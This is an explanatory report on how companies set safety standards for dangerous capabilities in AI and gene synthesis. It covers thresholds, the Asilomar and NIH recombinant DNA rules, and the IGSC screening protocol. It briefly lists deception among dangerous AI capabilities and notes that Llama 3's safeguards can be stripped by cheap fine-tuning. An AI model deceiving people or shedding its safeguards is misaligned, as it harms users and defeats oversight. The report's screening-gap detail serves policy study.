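# Industry-Led Safety Standards for Dangerous Capabilities in Biotechnology and AI

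## What does it mean for companies to set safety standards for dangerous capabilities?

Industry-led safety standards are shared, written rules that companies draft for testing, protecting or reporting on their own products. Two industries have written such rules for products that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and a group of them has agreed on how to check orders for material that could be used in a biological weapon. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have published policies on what they will do once a model can help with such a weapon. Stricter rules could reduce these companies' sales or delay their products, yet the companies have largely decided how strict the rules should be.

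### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is something a technology can do that could help cause mass harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists nine in AI models, including skill at cyberattacks, deception and "weapons acquisition", which includes giving workable instructions for assembling a biological weapon. The paper focuses on harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It notes that developers can train these capabilities into a model unintentionally and discover them only through testing. A gene synthesis company can identify its dangerous capabilities more easily because it knows what its machines can make.

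Gene synthesis companies build DNA from sequences that customers send them and ship it to the customers. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research, but the same machines can make stretches of a dangerous virus's genome, and a skilled person might rebuild the virus from them without ever having had a sample. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker could order the same sequence, so synthesis screening means checking both the DNA and the customer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry-led group, requires its members to do both under a common protocol.

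For AI, the standard example is a novice who tries a published laboratory method and fails. A model that can diagnose the failure from a description and suggest the next step might help the novice do work that normally takes years of practice. One developer's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, describes the worrying case as helping an individual with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the tool improves a person's chance of completing the harmful task compared with what they could do without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the usual comparison is with the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals, so a model that merely repeats a textbook adds little.

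Safety standards in AI and biotechnology depend on each other, because a weak standard in one industry leaves more for companies in the other to catch. AI models produce text and designs, so someone who uses one to plan a biological weapon may still need to order DNA, and the supplier can refuse to make it. Suppliers screen orders largely by comparing them with known pathogens, and a model that helps design unfamiliar sequences could make this screening less reliable.

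### Standards and thresholds

In its guidance to US agencies on using privately written standards, the White House budget office, OMB (2016), defines standards to include rules for products and production processes, definitions and test methods, but not codes of ethics or standards of personal conduct. A rule that names the tests a model must undergo before release would therefore count as a standard, provided that more than one company uses it, but a pledge to develop AI responsibly would not. On this reading, an AI company's safety framework, its published policy on the limits it sets itself and what it will do on reaching them, is closer to a draft that others might adopt.

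A threshold is the point at which a standard calls for more precautions, and a standard can define it by risk or by capability. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. US aviation rules, for instance, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as guiding a novice through a particular laboratory task, that triggers further testing or stronger safeguards once a model has it.

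*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. It recommends using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much added risk it will accept, trace how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and find the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its day-to-day decisions mainly on it. A company that sets a capability threshold without first deciding how much risk to accept is still accepting some level of risk, but hasn't specified it.

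### Five tasks

"Companies set the standards" can refer to any of five tasks, and the same hands need not hold them all.

Drafting means writing the text of a standard. An AI developer drafts its own framework, a consortium drafts a protocol for its members, and legislatures draft statutes. Evaluators also draft standards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote a common format for test tasks, which *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) cites as one of the few shared tools in the field.

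No experiment can settle what level of risk is acceptable. Someone has to weigh possible deaths against benefits and the cost of precautions. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In AI, companies have mostly made this decision themselves, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set out the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. An industry body can also make it; the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, a project of several AI developers, aims for common capability and risk thresholds for biology. Even an auditor can end up making the decision if a standard asks only for "adequate" safeguards without defining the term. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide, though they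 encourage companies to start experimenting now.

Testing means measuring a product against the rule. Shevlane and colleagues expect developers, outside researchers and independent auditors each to do some testing. They see no substitute for the developer's own tests, because its staff know the model best and have the most access to it. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer, the EU's AI Office or independent experts working for that office may run the tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that AI developers jointly fund shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons.

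Someone then has to audit the tester, because a model can pass a poor test. Paskov and colleagues cite Meta, which checked whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply with a little further training. The test therefore gave little evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker. A company can set up an internal unit, separate from the people who build the models, to look for such gaps. A consortium can monitor its members, an external auditor can examine the test records, and a state can send inspectors.

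Those who set or enforce safety standards differ most in their power to punish breaches. A company can discipline its staff or hold back its own release, and an auditor can withhold a certificate. A consortium can expel a member, but the severity of that penalty depends on the value of membership. A state can impose fines, and under the AI Act the AI Office can also order a developer to add safeguards or take a model off the market.

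### From company policy to state rule

At one end of the range, a single company is responsible for all five tasks and can rewrite its policy when it likes. A consortium, a group of companies that agree to work together for a common purpose, adds a shared code. Both are forms of self-regulation, in which companies write and apply rules that lack legal force. Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), a policy statement by the UK communications regulator, distinguishes self-regulation from other approaches by its lack of formal oversight and of any legal backstop. Ofcom expected self-regulation to work where an industry has a collective interest in solving the problem, and to fail where individual firms gain by staying out or by breaking the code.

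The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 schemes in consumer markets such as advertising and telecoms, describes how that failure happens. Drafters may weaken the rules to get enough firms to sign, and firms that don't join avoid the cost but still benefit if the scheme keeps formal regulation away. Governments formally helped develop fewer than half of the schemes, and consumer groups played a minor part. The review is a poor guide to how often such schemes succeed, because it left out cases where self-regulation had not worked and relied mostly on accounts that nobody had independently evaluated.

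A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms, sometimes under a government agency. People in AI policy usually cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as the model. US brokerage firms fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling an AI standards authority on FINRA, although The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to launch it without government oversight.

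*The Possibilities and Limits of Self-regulation* quotes Larry Irving, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, who observed that some people reserve "self-regulation" for powers that a government has formally delegated, as with stock exchanges, while others use it for anything an industry does on its own initiative. Two people who favour self-regulation can therefore disagree about whether a public authority should back it.

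Under co-regulation, industry drafts or applies the rules, but they have legal backing and a public authority can reject or enforce them. In a note reprinted in the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013), Ofcom said that a backstop body makes companies resolve conflicts between their commercial interests and the public's, or face a sanction. It added that even co-regulation struggles when the conflict is sharp, and that statutory regulation usually works best in those cases. Ofcom is itself a statutory regulator, and its experience comes from fields such as broadcasting and mobile content, where a failed scheme does far less damage than a pandemic would.

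Direct state rules are the furthest from industry-led standards. Examples include the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the subject of Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026). Both laws still leave some tasks to companies. The EU requires developers to evaluate their own riskiest models, and California requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks.

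### Formal standards bodies and consortia

Many standards come from organizations that exist only to make them. The best known is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, some private and some governmental. To start a new standard, a majority of a committee's participating members must approve a proposal, and at least five of them must nominate experts. The experts write drafts, the committee comments, and then all member bodies may vote. According to ISO, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from outside the committee, are negative. A draft that passes then faces a final vote under the same rule.

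The aim is consensus, which the international definition in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) describes as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adds openness to interested parties, a balance of interests, due process and a route of appeal. These criteria have legal weight in the United States because federal agencies must use standards from consensus bodies instead of government-written ones unless that would be unlawful or impractical, so a private committee's text can end up in a regulation.

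Under the American National Standards Institute's historical criteria for balance, no single interest group should make up more than a third of a body that writes safety-related standards (ANSI, 2021). A body that doesn't meet this limit can seek out more participants or get approval for another formula. *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) finds no generally accepted definition of terms like balance and openness, even among formal bodies. Still, a group made up entirely of AI developers would far exceed the one-third limit.

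Consortia usually work differently. Some admit any company that pays, and others admit members only by invitation. Updegrove (2014), a lawyer who had represented more than 100 standards groups, most of them consortia, defends them in *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments*. Updegrove says they spread in the early 1980s because formal bodies were too slow for information technology, partly since those bodies had to answer every objection in writing. Few consortia have a formal appeals process, and Updegrove sees little point in seating non-technical members in their working groups. That view is reasonable for file formats and network protocols, but Updegrove allows that balance criteria may make good sense for health and safety standards, which include those for pathogen DNA and bioweapons uplift.

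ISO's procedures also let industry take part. Company engineers can serve as ISO experts, and some of ISO's national members are industry bodies. But the procedures add a record of objections and a way for outsiders to block a draft.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules or rule-makers away from the public interest and towards its own. It can happen in a government agency or a private standards body.

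A lax safety threshold can result from honest error, ordinary lobbying or capture, and you cannot tell which from the threshold alone. In honest error, a committee sets the threshold too high because the best available tests understated what a model could do, and it would presumably correct the threshold when better tests appeared. In ordinary lobbying, a company argues openly for a looser threshold before officials who also hear its critics and remain free to refuse. In capture, the company prevails because the people deciding depend on it for money, future jobs or information, and the public bears the extra risk.

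### Questions to put to any such body

An account of how companies set a safety standard should cover who votes on the text and the choice of threshold, and whether people from outside the industry could ever outvote its members.

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that pay the agencies rating their bonds, an arrangement that undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes letting industry fund the building of testing tools but not the work of defining "safe".

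Companies currently give outside evaluators access to frontier models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. Some secrecy is justified. The Frontier Model Forum publishes material on AI and biological threats only after expert review, because the details could help an attacker. That risk is a good reason to keep test results off the internet, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a vetted auditor or a regulator.

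Company-set safety standards also raise the question of who can block a DNA order, a model release or the standard itself when the company concerned wants to go ahead. The EU's AI Office has that power over models on the European market, but a voluntary consortium has it only over members who choose to stay.

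## Did scientists' self-regulation of genetic engineering work?

Biologists limited some of their own experiments in the 1970s, before genetic engineering had any commercial use, and people still argue about how well the limits worked. By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different organisms. They usually copied this recombinant DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut. Nobody knew whether a laboratory strain carrying, for example, a gene from a tumour virus would die out or spread if it escaped. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the Academy set up a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg.

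### The pause and the Asilomar conference

Berg had already given up a plan to put tumour virus DNA into bacteria. About two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were planning the same thing. Their requests for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria, had revealed their plans to the suppliers, much as orders to gene synthesis companies can reveal customers' intentions today.

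In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). One type would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that their strains did not already carry. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself independently. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much of US biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee. The 11 signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had built some of the first recombinant plasmids, so the pause would also restrict some of the signatories' own research.

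The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. That may well be true, but it would have been hard to check. NIH was still planning a voluntary register of recombinant DNA researchers in 1976, so a breach during the pause would have become known only if someone disclosed it. The request was also fairly easy to follow, since it covered a narrow set of experiments and lasted about seven months.

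The pause ended with a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 people attended, including 16 members of the press and four lawyers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg and four co-authors, concluded that most work could resume if containment, meaning the barriers against escape, matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions were to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. The participants still wanted to defer some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and warned that large-scale use in industry might bring serious problems later.

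### How the NIH guidelines worked

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into conditions for its grants. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) banned some experiments and sorted the rest by estimated hazard, similar to how AI companies use capability thresholds to sort models by what they can do. Each class of experiment required a combination of physical and biological containment.

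Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches. P2 limited access during experiments, P3 added safety cabinets and inward airflow, and P4 was a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and treated waste. Biological containment relied on bacteria and plasmids that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. It had three levels, all using a bacterial strain called K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK1 meant existing K-12 systems. EK2 meant a weakened system in which the inserted DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment, and EK3 required further tests to confirm that weakness.

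Suppose a researcher wanted to cut up all the DNA in a monkey's liver, put random pieces into K-12 and look for an interesting gene. Biologists called this a shotgun experiment, because nobody knew in advance which genes the bacteria would receive. NIH assigned more containment as the source of the DNA came closer to humans, partly because the DNA might carry a hidden virus that could infect people. The main requirements for shotgun experiments in K-12, leaving aside special cases such as toxin-producing species, were:

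| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Monkeys and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |

The researcher had two options for the monkey experiment. One required an EK3 system, and none existed in June 1976. The other required an EK2 system and a P4 facility, but the advisory committee had approved the first EK2 system only that April, and there were few P4 facilities. Using uncontaminated embryonic tissue, which was less likely to contain viruses, would have lowered the requirement to P3 with EK2. Once the researcher had isolated a piece of DNA and shown that it contained no harmful genes, NIH could approve further work at P2 with EK1.

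Several bodies checked the work. A committee at the researcher's own institution certified the facilities, procedures and training. Scientists reviewing NIH grant applications judged whether the proposed containment was sufficient. The national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee approved the weakened bacteria, settled hard cases and proposed changes to the guidelines. A researcher who broke the rules would lose NIH funding.

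The NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The Asilomar terms allowed researchers to put a non-cancerous segment of the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli* with minimal containment, but NIH required P3 or P4 containment. NIH also expected voluntary compliance with the Asilomar terms to erode, because nobody could punish a breach. Self-regulation in the strict sense, with no outside enforcement, lasted only about two years for NIH-funded scientists. After that, scientists still did most of the drafting, but a government agency issued and enforced the rules.

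### Private companies and Congress

NIH had no such power over companies that took none of its money. Three weeks before releasing the guidelines, the agency met with industry representatives, and the drug manufacturers' association agreed to form a committee to consider whether its members could use the guidelines. Groups outside the federal government told NIH that they would follow "reasonable" guidelines designed for their specific needs, which left them to judge what was reasonable.

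*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most industries had decided to comply. This is stronger evidence of what companies intended than of what they did in their laboratories, where NIH could not enforce the rules by cutting off grants.

In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced bills to close this gap, with proposals ranging from a licensing system to a complete moratorium pending a risk assessment. The administration drafted its own bill, which would have required both publicly and privately funded researchers to register projects before starting them, according to *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, passed their full committees, but neither reached a floor vote. In 1980 Senator Stevenson introduced a milder bill, S.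 2234, which would only have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the health department of their work, but Congress took no action on it. Several states and local governments passed their own rules, so a company's legal duties depended on where it worked.

### Loosening the rules

Defenders of the scientists' approach can point out that the rules changed with experience, as the Asilomar participants had intended. NIH found its original guidelines unnecessarily restrictive and issued a revised version in December 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments using K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines.

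The loosening had limits. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code and removing all penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the advisory committee, composed mostly of scientists, voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

The relaxation was probably right for K-12. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reports that a 1981 assessment for Congress found the early fears of accidentally creating and losing dangerous microbes largely ill-founded, though it did not consider the techniques risk-free. NIH had already given a theoretical reason to expect this in 1976, when it calculated that if an engineered bacterium grew 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart, its share of a mixed population would fall from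 90 percent to one in a million in 207 generations, or about eight days.

It is less clear how much of the early loosening rested on systematic tests. NIH published its plan for a risk-assessment programme in April 1979, more than three months after the first revision took effect. Scientists had some experimental results by then, but they probably also relied on general judgment and several uneventful years.

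### Who decided, and what they left out

In mid-1976, all 16 members of the advisory committee came from science or medicine except Emmette Redford, a professor of government. If scientists count as a single interest group, their share of the committee far exceeded the American National Standards Institute's historical one-third limit for safety bodies. Some members also had several roles at once. David Hogness signed the 1974 letter, chaired the group that wrote the first draft of the guidelines, and did recombinant DNA research on fruit flies. In 1976 he argued for lower containment for embryonic DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, and the committee agreed, 8 to 4.

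Critics did have some say in the process, though. Most of the letters objecting to the committee's first proposed version called it too lax, so the committee appointed a new group under Elizabeth Kutter to revise it. Members then compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. The NIH director took the result to a second committee, with added advisers from law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and held an open meeting. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment, the congressional body that produced the 1981 assessment, later noted complaints that the public had too little part in the first guidelines. In December 1978, NIH added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists.

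NIH's double role as funder and overseer is harder to assess. The agency wanted the research to succeed, and one of its arguments against a funding ban was that it would threaten American leadership in biology. A regulator responsible only for safety would have had less reason to give that argument weight. But NIH could enforce the guidelines because it controlled the money, and after the bills failed in Congress, the alternative was often no federal enforcement. NIH later accepted the case for separating the roles in one area. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed leaving the approval of human gene-transfer experiments to the Food and Drug Administration, which had legal authority over them.

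The critics' strongest objection to Asilomar is its narrow agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign website GMWatch (2025), wrote that the organisers excluded human genetic modification and possible abuses of the research, leaving a discussion of "the means, not the ends". According to Inf'OGM (2025), the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer made a similar complaint in 1975. The narrow agenda may have helped participants agree on containment in a few days, but containment does not stop someone from deliberately releasing a pathogen.

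Scientists did give weapons some attention. In 1975 Baltimore asked the US arms control agency whether the Biological Weapons Convention covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, and the agency's general counsel replied that the treaty did. In June 1982 the advisory committee relied on the treaty when it declined to add a weapons ban to the guidelines. A ban would hardly have stopped a secret state programme, but it could have given local committees a reason to ask about misuse when they reviewed an experiment.

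The ethics of genetic engineering received fuller attention later, outside Asilomar. In 1980 the leaders of three national religious organisations complained that no government body was exercising adequate oversight of genetic engineering or seriously addressing its fundamental ethical questions. In *Splicing Life* (1982), published seven years after Asilomar, a presidential commission found the oversight of biological hazards adequate but examined the ethical and social issues.

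### What the lack of a disaster shows

No known disaster has come from recombinant DNA research, but this is limited evidence that self-regulation worked. The safety record from the strict early years would look the same whether containment prevented accidents or the experiments were harmless anyway. The record after 1981 is more informative, because researchers kept using E. coli K-12 without the federal containment rules. It suggests that this work was never very dangerous, which makes the original rules for it look too strict.

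That record provides little evidence about the experiments NIH had banned, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, because few people did them. It is also weak evidence about rare events. If 10,000 experiments passed without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as about one in 3,300 at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which is far too high for an event that might kill thousands of people.

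The case also does not show what scientists would have done if the evidence had shown their work to be dangerous. After 1976, almost every change to the rules made their work easier. The rules became stricter mainly between Asilomar and the NIH guidelines, when a government agency took over and critics could object to the drafts. A better test of self-regulation would be a case where researchers discovered a serious hazard in work they were already doing and had to stop it against their own interests.

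### The 2025 anniversary meeting

Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute held a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", at Asilomar in February 2025. More than 300 people attended, according to ISAAA AfriCenter. The agenda included much of what the 1975 meeting had left out. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists AI, pathogen research, biological weapons and the use of engineered organisms outside containment among the topics.

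The participants produced 27 separate statements, or "entreaties", according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. They did not agree on a common set of rules. The entreaties covered subjects including AI and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that each entreaty needed at least 30 participants as authors or endorsers. That was roughly a tenth of those present, so an entreaty does not necessarily represent the view of the whole meeting.

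GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) describes an open statement, issued before the meeting, in which campaigners, scientists and academics disputed the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals from it. Inf'OGM adds that private companies, which played little part in 1975, are now present throughout these fields and bring heavy financial demands. Funding conditions like those of 1976 would therefore cover less of the work today.

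The NIH advisory committee met immediately after the 1975 conference and proposed using the conference's recommendations as interim rules, while the 2025 entreaties went into an archive at Rice's library as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public.

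## How well has the gene synthesis industry policed itself?

In June 2006 a reporter for the British newspaper The Guardian bought a piece of smallpox DNA by mail order. The reporter gave an invented company name and the address of a London house, and ordered 78 base pairs, or letters, from a genome of about 185,000 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The piece cost US$61.11 and was harmless, according to Morton (2006) in *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears*. Scientists advising the newspaper had altered it so that cells couldn't read it, and rebuilding the virus from pieces that size would have taken about 3,500 orders and the skills of a university laboratory.

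The supplier, VH Bio, had not screened the order. Down To Earth's *DNA sequences of smallpox and other pathogens available online* quotes the company's chairman as saying that it did not usually screen orders of fewer than 100 letters and that no regulation required background checks. VH Bio later ran the sequence through its screening tests, which did not flag it. This surprised Robert Jones, a maker of screening software who had helped choose the sequence so that an ordinary database comparison would identify it.

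Blue Heron Biotechnology, in Washington state, began comparing orders with the genomes of known pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001. In the summer of 2006, it and six other firms formed a consortium to harmonise their practices and lobby for regulation they considered sensible. A 2004 US law had set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for making any virus containing more than 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence, a definition that arguably covered the harmless virus used as the smallpox vaccine. The consortium agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and gradually stopped working.

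A federal advisory board recommended in December 2006 that the US government require companies to screen. Officials chose voluntary guidelines instead, partly because they worried that binding rules would put American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA*. The draft guidelines took almost three years to appear, and the industry wrote its own rules in the meantime.

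### The contest between two codes

Five small German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in April 2007. Under their draft code, companies would compare every order with public databases by computer, and a human expert would judge any match with a dangerous organism. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, reports in *The New Self-Governance* (2017) that PhD biologists would have to study some orders for up to two hours. Maurer helped write the code, so he is well informed but not neutral.

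In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, proposed replacing the experts with a computer that would compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would keep up to date. This would be faster and cheaper, but it would miss things that existing methods caught. Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists’ hands* reproduces a passage in which Maurer told Nature that one company with a lower standard could drag the whole industry down, and called the dispute "a race to the bottom". Other companies resisted, and by September the two firms had withdrawn the plan, but they kept holding secret meetings with other large suppliers about an alternative to the German code.

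The IASB finished its code at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 November 2009. Lok found in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that few companies outside the association were ready to sign, even though Geneart and Blue Heron said their practices differed little from the code. The larger companies objected because the workshop had left the technical details to a future group of experts, and they did not want key decisions made by people who were not directly accountable to them. The IASB also planned to certify companies every year and was considering sending them fake orders to test whether they screened.

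About two weeks later, Geneart, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and their own protocol. The five companies said they represented about 80 percent of world gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). By contrast, Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) names only one signatory from outside the German association, Generay Biotech of Shanghai.

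The German group prevailed on how screening should work, but not on who would run it. The IGSC protocol kept expert review and differed from the IASB's code only in minor details. But the IASB had drafted its code openly with any firm that wished to take part, whereas the five large suppliers had written the IGSC protocol in private, and only IGSC members would have a say in later versions. The IGSC protocol became the industry's standard, probably mainly because of market share, since the five companies had most of the capacity and did not need other firms to sign on.

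Large customers might have pushed suppliers toward a stricter standard. Maurer's theory is that a few big buyers can impose a standard on an entire industry, because a supplier that loses them cannot cover its fixed costs. AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest customers, sent observers to the Cambridge workshop and clearly wanted suppliers to regulate themselves. But it avoided endorsing any particular level of effort, so suppliers were free to choose how strict to be.

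On 27 November the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft guidance. Maurer writes that it came after heavy lobbying by the American firms, relied entirely on computers and asked for less than the companies had just agreed to do. He adds that executives then argued that further private standards were unnecessary, and work on them essentially stopped. However, the draft did tell companies to investigate the customer after a match, so people still had a role. Maurer's claim that work stopped also deserves some caution, because his source is Markus Fischer, the chief architect of the losing code. Still, a participant at a scientific workshop in January 2010 raised a similar concern, warning that firms which favoured cheap screening would adopt the government's method and that their competitors would have to follow.

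### What happens to an order

In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered about 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus from Blue Heron. The virus causes a haemorrhagic fever, and scientists had discovered it in Zambia less than a year before. Blue Heron identified the sequence, reviewed the order, concluded that the laboratory presumably wanted two coat-protein genes for vaccine research, and filled the order.

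Under the IGSC protocol, a company first checks the sequence a customer has ordered. Software compares the entire DNA sequence with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and with at least one large public databank, such as GenBank. It also translates the DNA into the proteins it could encode and compares those, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

The company checks every customer, including those who order harmless DNA. It collects a shipping address, institution, country, telephone number and email address, and looks up the customer's name on government lists of barred parties. If the customer wants DNA from a regulated pathogen, the company also verifies them independently and asks what the DNA is for. Since 2017, members have also promised to supply such DNA only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and industrial laboratories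 doing legitimate research.

If the software finds a match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, accept it subject to further customer review, or reject it. Most matches are innocent, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones and vaccine researchers often need pathogen DNA. Members keep their screening and customer records for at least eight years, the time limit for prosecution under the US law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose.

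Sources differ on how firm the refusal rules are. Issues in Science and Technology reports that members must reject any order encoding a complete infectious virus or working toxin on the US list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most tightly. They must also refuse suspicious customers and notify the police. In its launch announcement, the consortium said only that companies "reserve the right" to refuse orders and notify authorities. Because a refused customer could try another supplier, members alert each other to orders that cause them serious concern, but companies outside the consortium do not receive these alerts.

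### How short, which pathogens and how close a match

The screening protocol contains three settings that together decide which orders a person ever looks at. Each one trades missed dangers against false alarms.

The most disputed question was how long a sequence had to be before companies should screen it. HHS's 2009 draft covered double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs. Some commenters called that number arbitrary, and HHS agreed. The final guidance of October 2010 told companies to screen all double-stranded orders, but their systems only had to catch dangerous stretches of 200 base pairs or more. It left out oligonucleotides, the short single strands that most DNA suppliers sold, because rebuilding a pathogen from them was harder and screening them would have been a much bigger burden. The guidance therefore would not have covered the Guardian's purchase, which had helped bring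 it about.

Laboratories have since become much better at joining short pieces into long ones, so the 200-letter limit now offers less protection. In May 2020 the IGSC added a recommendation to screen oligonucleotide pools, which are mixtures of many short sequences. HHS's revised guidance of October 2023 went further, asking companies to start screening sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (letters) within three years. This guidance is also voluntary, and a separate attempt to tie screening to federal research funding has been in doubt since a 2025 executive order.

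A shorter limit brings more false alarms, mainly because of shared ancestry. A harmless bacterium and its dangerous relative inherited many of the same genes, and 50 letters often contain too few differences to tell them apart. Two unrelated sequences of that length will practically never match by coincidence, because there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possibilities.

In 2010 HHS told companies to screen for pathogens that the law already regulated, which meant select agents and, for foreign orders, organisms under export control. Companies therefore did not have to decide what was dangerous, or restrict an organism's DNA when anyone could legally buy the organism. But the SARS virus was not on the select agent list, because officials feared that listing it would hamper public health research. Several commenters wanted a broader list, and HHS declined. A National Academies study had found that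 same year that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence whether it would cause disease.

The IGSC's database went somewhat further than the American lists. By 2017 it included the shared export-control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments, along with other national lists, and members had to update it every year. They also agreed not to make anything whose closest match was smallpox. But the database still mainly covered organisms that some government already regulated. In January 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, an unregulated relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The 2023 guidance extended screening to unlisted sequences that scientists know contribute to disease or toxicity. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), had already cautioned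 that deciding which sequences to include would be subjective and that experts would disagree.

The last setting is what counts as a match. One approach compares each order only with a list of dangerous sequences and flags anything similar. This produces many false positives, because an ordinary gene from a harmless microbe can closely resemble its counterpart in a pathogen. HHS instead chose "best match", in which software compares the order with a large database and flags it only if the closest match is a listed organism. If a harmless species matches equally well, the order passes. Best match greatly reduces the review work, but it misses dangerous sequences whose closest match is not on the list.

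HHS also considered asking companies to flag everything above a fixed degree of similarity. It rejected this because it would require far more expert time and any threshold would be arbitrary. The IGSC's 2017 protocol allows methods other than best match and calls for human judgment on ambiguous results. On paper, the industry's rule was therefore stricter than the government's for most of 2017 to 2023.

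### The price of a careful check

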